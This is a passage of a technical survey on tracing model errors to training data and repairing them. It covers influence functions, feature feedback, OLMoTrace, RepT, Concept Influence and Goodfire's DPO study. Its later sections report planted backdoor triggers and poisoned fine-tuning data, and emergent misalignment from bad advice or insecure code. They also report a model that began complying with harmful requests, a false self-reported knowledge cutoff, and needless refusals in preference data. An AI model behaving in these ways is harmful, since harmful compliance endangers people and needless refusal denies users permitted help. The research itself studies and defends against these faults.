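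The procedure raised accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 points on average, about 2.5 points more than training on the anchors directly. Accuracy did not improve on the part of HANS that tests general word overlap, although the loss fell there. When the researchers drew the helpful pairs from HANS's own training data, which the model had not seen, accuracy rose by more than 5.9 points. With ANLI, a harder collection of sentence pairs, the same approach raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points. These results do not show whether the model became worse on ordinary sentence pairs.

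On Amazon reviews, training on either helpful examples or the anchors made little difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that the anchors did not represent the test reviews well enough. The choice of errors to repair may therefore matter as much as the choice of witnesses.

The repeated search was practical only because FastIF computes influence scores for a shortlist of nearest neighbours. This cut the time for one test pair from more than two hours to about a minute and a half on four graphics processors. But a shortlist of 5,000 of the roughly 390,000 training pairs contained only about 20 percent of the most influential ones.

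### Removing the examples behind a failure

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, start from a group of errors instead of a single one. They train the model a little further on the correct answers to these errors, with a penalty on changing the parameters that matter most to the old data. The penalty uses a simplified Fisher information matrix. Each training example z then gets a score:

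conflict(z) = log P(label of z, before the extra training) − log P(label of z, after it)

A positive score means the model became worse at z as it learned to correct the errors. The designer removes the examples with the highest scores, and can then either train the model further on the remaining data or erase their influence on the model by raising the loss on them under the same kind of penalty. Both approaches keep the existing model, whereas retraining from scratch could lose some of its good properties.

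Tanno and colleagues swapped labels between similar classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, or photographs of cats and dogs. They used half of the resulting test errors to find the harmful training examples and the other half to test whether the repair generalised. Removing the examples their method ranked as most harmful corrected more of the errors than using other rankings did, without noticeably worsening performance on the test inputs that the model had classified correctly. On the digits, removing about 1,000 examples worked better than removing exactly the mislabelled ones. But that was about a third of the 3,000 training digits, far more than a designer would want to delete without inspecting them.

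Another experiment shows that a training example can look faulty without causing the model's errors, so a designer who sees a noisy witness and blames the noise can make the wrong repair. The researchers added random visual noise to about 12 percent of the training images. Removing all the noisy images and retraining corrected few of the errors. Selecting images by conflict score left out most of the noisy ones and picked others, including badly formed digits, close-up views of vehicles and a real image with a wrong label. Removing these corrected more errors.

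### Fixing one case and harming others

Any change to the data or the parameters can alter outputs unrelated to the original error. Suppose a designer deletes the three readmitted children from the hospital data. The only child left was not readmitted, so the misclassified child may now get the right prediction. But the model could miss children who do need to return, which may be the more harmful error in medicine.

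The designer should count separately the similar errors the repair corrects and the correct outputs it spoils. Percentages can mislead because the groups differ in size. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs, correcting 30 percent of its errors gains 30 correct outputs, while spoiling 3 percent of its correct outputs loses 27. Retraining alone also changes some outputs, correcting a few old errors and creating new ones. The designer can separate the repair's effect from these changes by comparing it with the removal of random examples, as Tanno and colleagues did.

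Tanno and colleagues found that correcting errors can compete with preserving correct outputs. On photographs with swapped labels, their erasing method corrected up to 5 percent more of the errors than an older method that makes a single large step. The older method preserved more of the correct outputs, but by less than 1 percent. Which method is better depends on how serious the errors are, so the designer should decide how much harm is acceptable before seeing the results.

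Small updates reduce the risk. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that influence scores predict an example's effect over only a limited number of training steps, so it proposes correcting an error with at most 50 further steps on a batch of 50 influential examples mixed with ordinary training data. The designer can vary the weight of the influential examples and track the share of other predictions that stay the same. That share measures disruption more than harm, because an unchanged prediction may still be wrong.

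*NeuRecover* (2022) uses the history of a network's training to repair it while limiting regressions, which are new errors on inputs that the network used to get right. It was especially effective when the designer wanted to fix particular kinds of failure without regressions. But a test set may contain too few examples of a rare case to reveal a regression, so repairs should also be easy to undo. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) includes this among the principles for correcting a model through its explanations. The designer should keep the old labels, the deleted examples and the previous parameters, so that if a new error appears later, they can undo the repair and see whether the error goes away.

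## Correcting a model by naming what separates the pair

An annotator who uses CINCER can only change labels. If both labels are right, the annotator cannot tell the model why the two examples differ, although someone who knows the subject could often name a feature that separates them. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced a formal scheme for learning from such features, called discriminative feature feedback, and proved a limit on how many mistakes a learner makes when it receives these corrections.

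### The exchange between learner and teacher

Examples arrive one at a time. The learner predicts a label for each and justifies it by showing an earlier example with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new example and false of the earlier one. A feature is any yes-or-no property, including a negative one such as "has no backbone".

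The learner uses the label of the first example it saw as its default prediction. It also keeps a list of rules, each with a label, the example that gave rise to it, and some conditions. What it does after a mistake depends on where the prediction came from:

- If a rule gave the wrong label, the learner adds the condition that the named feature must be absent.
- If no rule applied and the default was wrong, the learner starts a new rule for the correct label. The rule's only condition is that the named feature must be present.

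Suppose the first animal is a horse, so that "horse" is the default.

| New animal | Prediction and example shown | Teacher's correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Horse, like the first horse | Zebra: stripes | Stripes → zebra |
| Tiger | Zebra, like the first zebra | Tiger: eats meat | Stripes and doesn't eat meat → zebra |
| Another tiger | Horse, like the first horse | Tiger: eats meat | The zebra rule, plus: eats meat → tiger |

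After these three mistakes, the learner gets horses, zebras and tigers right. It needed to see two tigers because the first correction only narrowed the zebra rule.

The teacher has to name a feature that separates the pair, but the feature doesn't have to identify a class on its own. Stripes alone, for example, don't identify a zebra. Dasgupta and colleagues contrast such features with predictive features, such as the word "filibuster" in an article about politics, which point to a class wherever they appear. The explanation is also faithful by design, because the example shown is the one whose rule (or default label) produced the prediction, whereas a twin system finds its example by a separate search.

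### A limit on the number of mistakes

The proof assumes that the examples fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know. All members of a group have the same label, though several groups may share a label, as land mammals and marine mammals do. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other, and the teacher always names such a feature. If the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, "lives in water" is a good correction because it separates the seahorse's group from the horse's, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals.

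Under these assumptions the learner makes at most m² mistakes, even if there are infinitely many features. The argument has three steps:

1. Every condition in a rule comes from a feature that holds for whole groups. The rule therefore always fits every member of the group its example came from.
2. A later member of that group will match the existing rule, so it can't start a second one. There are at most m rules.
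3. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to one rule. A rule starts with one condition, and each further condition permanently excludes at least one of the m − 1 other groups, so no rule has more than m conditions.

With m rules of at most m conditions each, there can be at most m² mistakes. In the run above, m is 3, so the limit is 9.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) constructs a problem in which either of two features might separate each pair of groups, and each correction shows which feature does so for only one pair. With m groups there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of mistakes has to grow with m².

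With m = 50 groups, the limit of m² mistakes is 2,500. In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer called m² mistakes prohibitive for tasks such as learning why someone likes a film, where there may be very many groups. Dasgupta and colleagues also proved a limit of m times the number of different features the teacher uses, so using only ten features lowers the limit for 50 groups to 500. A designer acting as the teacher should therefore reuse features and choose ones that hold for many similar examples. If each feature separates only the two examples being compared, every example is in effect its own group and the limit is meaningless.

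Dasgupta and colleagues tried the algorithm on 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes, and in one run it made 14 mistakes. The teacher was a program that picked at random among the features that separated the two animals, so the run didn't test whether people can name good features. Some of the learned rules are also misleading when read alone. One classifies any animal with fins and no legs as a fish, which would include dolphins if an earlier rule didn't already classify animals that give milk as mammals.

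### When the teacher makes mistakes

One bad correction can cause lasting errors. Suppose the teacher mislabels a zebra foal as a horse and names "young" as the difference from the adult zebra shown for comparison. The learner adds "not young" to its zebra rule and from then on classifies zebra foals as horses.

Dasgupta and Sabato use the term "exceptions" for examples that don't fit the groups. Some are the teacher's errors and others are real oddities, such as the platypus. In principle, the original algorithm could treat an exception as correct and give it its own group, but the other groups would then have to split until a single feature separated each of them from the exception. In one case they describe, one exception splits a group into at least d + 1 groups, where d is the number of available features. Since d may be unlimited, the m² limit becomes useless.

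Their own algorithm adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could produce that correction. It also deletes rules that show signs of having come from an exception. With k exceptions in total, it makes at most (m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) mistakes.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gets a much better guarantee from a simpler algorithm. The algorithm adds each condition immediately, as the original does, but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. New rules start with no conditions, so a sound rule needs at most one condition for each of the m − 1 other groups. A rule with m conditions must therefore involve an exception. With k exceptions, the limit on mistakes is m(m − 1) + mk. For ten groups and five exceptions that might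 all produce the same correction, the limit falls from 915 mistakes to 140.

Each exception can still cause m mistakes. Sabato reduced this to about six for the special case in which every group has its own label. The correct label then identifies the rule that should have applied, so the learner can remove one bad condition and keep the rest of the rule. The expected number of mistakes in this case is at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k. For ten groups, this guarantee is the better one when there are more than 22 exceptions.

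If the examples arrive at random and 2 percent are exceptions, the general limit for ten groups still allows a long-run error rate of 20 percent. Sabato proved that a learner can get arbitrarily close to 2 percent, but the algorithm in the proof is not computationally efficient.

### Teachers who don't think in groups

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They define a teacher as any two functions, one that labels each example and one that gives a separating feature for each pair of examples with different labels. For a given set of possible teachers, they define the DFF dimension and prove that it equals the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee.

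One example shows how much naming a feature can help a learner. Each input has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the label is the value of one of them. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent who chooses the inputs can make it err every time. With feature feedback, it needs to make only one mistake. It keeps predicting "no" and showing an example in which every feature is absent. The first time this prediction is wrong, the teacher names the feature that determines the label.

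Errors by the teacher can add many mistakes, however. If up to k rounds contain errors, a learner that starts afresh whenever it has made more than d mistakes will make at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes in total. For some sets of teachers, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 5, these bounds are 65 and 53. In ordinary learning from labels, the corresponding guarantee is k plus a term of the order of √(kd) + d, so each extra error adds far fewer mistakes when k is large.

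The teacher in this proof is contrived. The features it names reveal nothing about the correct labelling until the learner has received d of them for the same displayed example. If that example has the wrong label, all d corrections are wasted. Real teachers are unlikely to be so unhelpful, but the case shows why a designer should check the witness's label before using a feature that separates it from the test input. Under the original assumption about groups, errors do far less harm than in this worst case, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open what determines the harm in general.

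### Why a difference is more than two descriptions

In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) consider a system that, like CINCER, questions a user's label by showing a similar case. The user might answer that some property is much larger in the new case, which is an explanation of the form "X is different from Y because of A". Dix and colleagues argue that storing this as two ordinary explanations, "X because of A" and "Y because of not A", loses information, in particular because neither mentions what X and Y have in common.

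For the horse and the zebra, the two explanations would be "a zebra because it has stripes" and "a horse because it has no stripes". The first also fits a tiger, and the second a cow. The original comparison showed only that stripes matter among animals that otherwise look like horses. The teacher had no reason to mention hooves, because both animals have them.

Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm also loses this information whenever it starts a new rule, which is why the learner in the run above mistook a tiger for a zebra. Requiring hooves as well as stripes would have prevented that mistake. But the learner can't copy everything the two animals share into the rule, because if both happened to be standing on grass, the rule would reject a zebra on sand. The algorithm does better when it narrows an existing rule, because it adds the new condition to the ones already there.

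Dix and colleagues suggest something similar for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. The program starts where the tree classifies X and moves up to the nearest point that both examples with A and examples without A reach. It inserts a test for A there and rebuilds the tree below. The tests higher up then supply some of the shared context. Dix and colleagues present this as a starting point and report no experiments.

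### Can people name the feature?

People name useful features more readily when they compare examples than when they describe them one at a time. Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, asked ten people to tag video clips of ten signs from American Sign Language, all performed by the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The 33 tags mostly described his hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing, and every tag fitted all ten clips. When the researchers showed people three clips and asked for a feature that two of them shared, people named features that distinguished the signs.

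But people tend to name the same obvious features repeatedly. With random sets of three signs, 60 percent of the answers were about whether the sign used one hand or two. Zou and colleagues avoided this by showing only sets in which the features already named could not tell the signs apart. Discriminative feature feedback avoids the repetition automatically when a rule makes a mistake, because the new example and the one shown both satisfy all of the rule's conditions, so the teacher has to name a new feature.

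For text, people can highlight the words that matter. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with highlights on single texts rather than differences between pairs. They trained a language model on film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. Adding highlights to a quarter of the training reviews raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 79.0 to 84.5 percent, while its accuracy on film reviews hardly changed.

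Highlighting didn't help with language inference. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this may be because annotators had highlighted 80 percent of the vocabulary at least once in the inference data, compared with 21 percent in the film reviews. In inference, the same word may support either answer, and the useful feature is often a relation between the sentences, such as "same words, but with the roles reversed". A designer can easily state this relation but can't express it by highlighting a word.

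### Can a neural network use it?

The learner's rules work only if each new input can be checked for the named feature. In a table of animals, "stripes" may already be a column. For photographs, people would have to label the feature or train a detector for it. Zou and colleagues found that workers took less than a second per image when they labelled many at once.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, used named differences without needing a detector at test time. They trained an image network on 25 bird species, with only 15 photographs of each, and found the pairs of species whose embeddings overlapped most. For each pair, they asked an amateur birdwatcher how to tell the two species apart. One answer was that a ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while a California gull has a red spot there. A simple program extracted the word "bill", and the researchers cropped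 the bill from every training photograph of both gulls. They then merged the two species into one class in the main classifier and trained a small second classifier to separate them, using the whole photographs and the crops.

Twelve such answers raised accuracy from 59.5 to 76.1 percent, about as much as doubling the number of training photographs did. Accuracy still reached 66 to 67 percent without the crops, so part of the gain came from the second classifiers. Crops of randomly chosen body parts gave 64.4 percent, so it mattered that the birdwatcher named the right part. This also partly answers another NIPS reviewer's complaint that discriminative feature feedback leaves nearly all the work to the user.

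However, the program reduced the answer to "bill", which left out the black ring and the red spot. The network therefore learned where to look but had to work out from the labels what to look for. The method also requires the bill's location in each training photograph, which this dataset already recorded. Liang and colleagues tried ordinary descriptions of single photographs too, such as "a white bird with a grey wing and orange eyes and beak", which fits both gulls. These descriptions did not improve accuracy.

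A named difference can also show which feature a network should rely on less. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that mistook a Model B200 aircraft for a DC-3. The descriptions that separated the two aircraft were about landing gear, and the researchers corrected the error by deleting the network's concept of landing gear. The birdwatcher's answers had the opposite effect, so a designer has to find out whether the network is neglecting the named feature or misreading it.

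Some differences have no name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, asked models that process images and text to match a marked point in one photograph with one of four points in another. An 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step was right 65.3 percent of the time for parts with common names, such as a bicycle pedal, but only 47.9 percent for parts without one, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Comparing the model's internal embeddings directly raised accuracy to 68.6 percent for named parts and 61.6 percent for unnamed ones. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information about the unnamed parts, but the model used it poorly in its answers.

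Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes improved their performance, so a designer who can see a difference but has no word for it could invent a word and teach it with examples. Training the models directly on the matching task improved their performance more, and the models then relied less on names.

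## Tracing a language model's unwanted output to its training text

A digit classifier learns from one set of labelled pictures, but a large language model learns from several bodies of text in turn, and a fault may come from any of them. OLMo 2 32B is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all of its training data. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in about 4.6 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continued this on another 34 billion tokens. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, used only 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04 percent of the total. The post-training data included example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

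The outputs are also harder to explain because a response may contain hundreds of tokens that draw on different texts. The fault is often a tendency across many responses, such as flattering the user, so a designer may have no single test input to explain.

### Finding the same words in the training data

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows which parts of a model's response appear word for word in its training data. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data, which would take far too much computation with influence functions.

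The search relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose a response contains "the cat ran", and the entries on either side of where this phrase would go in the index are "the boat sank" and "the cat sat". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. A single lookup therefore establishes that "the cat" appears in the training data and "the cat ran" does not. OLMoTrace does one such lookup for each token in the response, all in parallel, and then takes these steps:

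1. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the smallest products. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The number kept is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each match.
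4. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the response, using BM25.

In 98 conversations, responses averaged 458 tokens, so OLMoTrace kept about 23 matches per response. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, without graphics processors.

A matching document did not necessarily cause the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause, or even as evidence that the output is true. For example, the news site GeekWire reports that after Anthropic traced how one of its models worked out 36 + 59, Ai2 found the same sum and its answer, 95, several times in Ai2's own training data. A model trained on these data might have memorised the answer, but a model that can add would also answer 95. Testing the model on sums that are not in the data would help show which explanation is right. Exact matching also misses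 documents that influenced the output but use different words.

Ai2 used OLMoTrace to find the likely source of a false statement by its 13-billion-parameter model, as Liu reports in *Going beyond open data* (2025). The model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pre-training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August 2023 date in post-training examples, so Ai2 removed texts containing such dates from the post-training data of its 32-billion-parameter model.

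The match is much better evidence here than in the arithmetic case, because a model can work out a sum but not a false date about itself. Still, Liu says only that the model "may have learned" the date from these examples, and does not report retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without them. Removing the examples may stop a model from repeating someone else's date, but it doesn't give the model the right one. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research showing that the date a model gives often doesn't match its actual knowledge.

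### Comparing activations and their gradients

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT, which can link an output to training examples that use different words. The designer supplies an unwanted response and the fine-tuning data. For the response and for each training example, RepT joins two lists of numbers from the same layer into a signature:

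signature = [activation at the last token of the prompt, gradient at the first token of the response]

The activation summarises the request. The gradient measures how the loss changes with the activation, rather than with the parameters, so it shows how the activation would have to change to make the response more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two signatures. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if none stands out.

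Li and colleagues tested RepT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. They planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data and counted how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted. In one task, 250 of 5,000 examples contained harmful answers. In another, 5 percent of the prompts began with "TY", which triggered an altered response. In the third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a false fact, such as "Na" instead of "Ag" as the symbol for silver. The methods they compared with RepT included influence functions, TracIn and four other gradient methods.

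| Planted examples | Share of RepT's top 100 | Share for the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Trigger "TY" | 100% | 5–10% |
| False facts | 88–98% | 34–53% |

RepT can also score each token of a training example. After one model identified element 47 as Na, RepT highlighted "Na" in a training answer about the metal in Roman coins. A designer could then correct that token instead of deleting the example.

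These tests show that RepT finds planted examples, but not that the examples it ranks highest caused the output. In the first task, any method that separates harmful requests from harmless ones would have done well, and the activation at the end of the prompt may be enough to separate them. Li and colleagues call the highlighted phrases causal, but they did not retrain the model without the top-ranked examples.

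### Replacing the test output with a concept

Fine-tuning a language model on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. These answers are difficult to explain with a single witness because they may have nothing in common with the training data. For example, one standard test question is what the model would do as ruler of the world, and an example of insecure code hardly resembles any answer to that.

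*Concept Influence* (2026) therefore measures influence on a concept, such as "evil", instead of on a particular output. The concept is a direction v in one layer of the model, chosen so that the dot product v · a is large when the activation a comes from text that shows the concept. The effect of giving a training example z more weight is then proportional to

−∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This differs from the ordinary influence function only in the first gradient, which measures how the parameters affect the concept instead of the test loss.

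The paper also derives two cheaper scores by leaving out the Hessian and the terms that connect activations to parameters:

projection difference = v · (activation for the training response − activation for the model's own response)

vector filter = v · (activation for the training response)

Suppose that v · a is 3 for one training response and 2.8 for the model's own response to the same prompt. For a second training example, the values are 2 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, 3 against 2, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, 2 against 0.2. This is because the model already responds to the first prompt in nearly the same way as the training response, so it has little to learn from that example.

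The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the models, and had another language model rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating. For insecure code, *Concept Influence* reports a rating of roughly 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on a subset selected for its influence.

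Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets but was no faster. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. These two faster methods worked well when the bad data were close to the test questions, as with misaligned opinions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

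The method can also summarise what the influential examples have in common. The researchers grouped training data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions gave high ranks to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence gave them to topics such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing the examples behind Concept Influence's topics reduced the evil rating more than removing those behind the other topics, which is evidence that the topics it found contributed to the behaviour.

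The effects were smaller on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5 percent of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. Part of this reduction probably came from training on less data, since the evil rating generally rose with the amount of data.

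### Bad examples with unequal influence

When half the examples in a dataset are good, a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed this shortcut by using only bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, and did the same with advice about education and cars. Another language model rated ten answers to each of 44 questions on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. The model rarely gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but about 45 percent of its answers were misaligned afterwards.

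To measure influence on the tendency as a whole, Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer by its rating minus the average rating for that question, then added up the weighted gradients. Good and bad answers get opposite signs, so whatever they have in common, such as being advice in English, largely cancels out. They compared the result with the gradient of each training example, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. For each row of the following table, they trained the model 12 times with different random settings.

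| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

WildGuard is an existing classifier for harmful text. It scores how bad an example looks, but this did not predict well how much harm the example does in training.

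Even the examples with the least influence did some harm. A model trained on a selected 5 percent of the advice gave misaligned answers 20 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the selection. Paulo and colleagues also divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally increased with the group's influence, so the influence was spread across the dataset rather than concentrated in a few very harmful examples. Deleting the most influential fifth would still leave a model that gives misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, so a designer would do better to drop the whole dataset.

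Another experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. This is a reason to be cautious about tests like RepT's, which score a method by how many planted examples it finds, because the method that finds the most bad examples may not find the ones with the largest effect.

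The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, most rank correlations between models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some were negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A designer therefore can't safely reuse another model's witnesses, even for the same data.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples matter more than others. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by these traits changed the model less than selecting them by influence. A designer who looked at one highly ranked piece of advice would probably not see what made it so harmful.

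### Tracing a fault to preference pairs

Researchers deliberately created the faults in these experiments. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault that arose by accident when Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B. It appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor (no more than 50 words)". Afterwards it often complied, but it still refused if the request had no word limit.

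The witness here is a pair of responses, so the method compares differences:

behaviour vector = activation for the response after DPO − activation for the response before DPO

pair vector = activation for the accepted response − activation for the rejected response

All the activations come from the model before DPO and are averaged over the response. Goodfire averaged the behaviour vector over 150 harmful requests and ranked the 378,000 training pairs by their cosine similarity to it. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the accepted response was a poem that mocked a public figure's appearance.

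Goodfire then changed the data, repeated DPO and tested the model on 120 requests from real users. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 percent, without lowering scores for mathematics or instruction-following or making the model refuse more harmless requests. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 percent but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Both reductions were larger than those from a gradient method or a language model that judged how toxic each response was, though these two methods did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language model judge.

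Goodfire describes the top-ranked pairs as apparently mislabelled. The lowest-ranked pairs suggest a second problem, needless refusals. In one, the user asked for a sarcastic review of the inconsistencies in a children's television show, and the accepted response was a refusal. Training on this data therefore rewarded compliance with some harmful requests and refusal of some harmless ones. Removing or swapping the top-ranked pairs leaves the needless refusals in the data.

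Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. Removing everything written by the four most problematic models produced the largest reduction in harmful responses, 84 percent. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on two other versions of Ai2's open data also made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

### Training the model to name its source

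If designers repair models by removing whole sources, they mainly need to know which source to remove. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained language models to name it. They gave each dataset a tag and added a second version of every training example, which had a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training loss is

L(answer, given the prompt) + β L(answer and tag, given the debug marker and the prompt)

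where β sets the weight of the second part. Without the marker, the finished model simply answers. With it, the model also names a dataset.

Mo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on four datasets by supervised fine-tuning and on a fifth by reinforcement learning. The datasets covered fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, both DebugLM models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time. Searching the training data for similar text identified the right dataset 57 to 58 percent of the time with BM25 and 91 to 92 percent with embeddings. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than the DebugLM models, at 98 to 99 percent.

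DebugLM outperformed the other methods when the answers contained little text. On two datasets converted into multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers, it still named the right source, while the other methods' accuracy fell sharply. It also outperformed them with finer tags, such as one for each of 199 authors. For questions that combined two sources, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled answers more than 99 percent of the time. This test is lenient because it doesn't penalise wrong tags.

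These results do not show that the named dataset caused the answer. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1 percent of the questions on hazardous knowledge correctly before this training and 78.2 percent after it. The dataset contributed little to these answers, yet DebugLM tagged it as the source every time. The tag identifies which dataset a question and answer belong with, which is why an outside classifier can do the job as well. Mo and colleagues would have had to retrain without the dataset to establish a cause.

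The researchers also trained the models to refuse a question if a tag before the prompt matched the question's source. The models refused nearly all questions from the dataset that matched the tag and almost none from the others. A designer who discovers a bad source could block it this way until a retrained model is ready, but only if the original training included the tags.

### Behaviours that survive the removal of their witnesses

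Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove ordinary assistant habits. They fine-tuned a mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, giving politically liberal answers, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC, activations, a trained probe and a language model judge, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained.

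For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples, and refusal was the only clear exception. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10 percent did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold type.

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, and most of the behaviours still appeared. They suggest that the model had already learned in mid-training to act as an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out this persona and all the behaviours that come with it. Refusal didn't increase with coding problems alone, but it returned when they added the examples that their methods had linked to it. This is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse. Goodfire's success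 with OLMo 2 fits this pattern, because that fault was also about whether to refuse.

The experiments used a small, low-compute version of fine-tuning. The model gave a usable answer only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's published model, so the measurements may have missed some effects. But the same methods worked on a case of emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed half of the mixture. The rate of misaligned answers was 18.7 percent with nothing removed, 13.9 percent with random removal, 12.2 percent with EK-FAC, 2.7 percent with the probe and zero with the judge.

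This seems to conflict with the finding by Paulo and colleagues that influence is at least as useful as a harmfulness classifier. The number of examples removed may explain much of the difference. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so a good classifier could remove nearly all of the bad advice, and the judge removed 97 percent. When a designer can remove only some of the bad examples, it matters more to choose the ones with the largest effect.

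### When one document is enough

A single document is informative when the output contains a specific detail that the model is unlikely to produce without a source, such as the false August 2023 date. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions a similar case at Anthropic, which found that certain datasets had led Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. A designer can search the training data for such a detail, read the few documents that contain it, and remove or correct them.

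When the unwanted output is a tendency, one document can only illustrate the kind of data that might be responsible. The poem about the public figure helps a designer understand what Goodfire's ranking found, but removing one pair out of 378,000 would hardly change the model, so the designer has to test a group of examples. If the examples share no wording or topic, as with emergent misalignment, the designer can use a concept to rank them.

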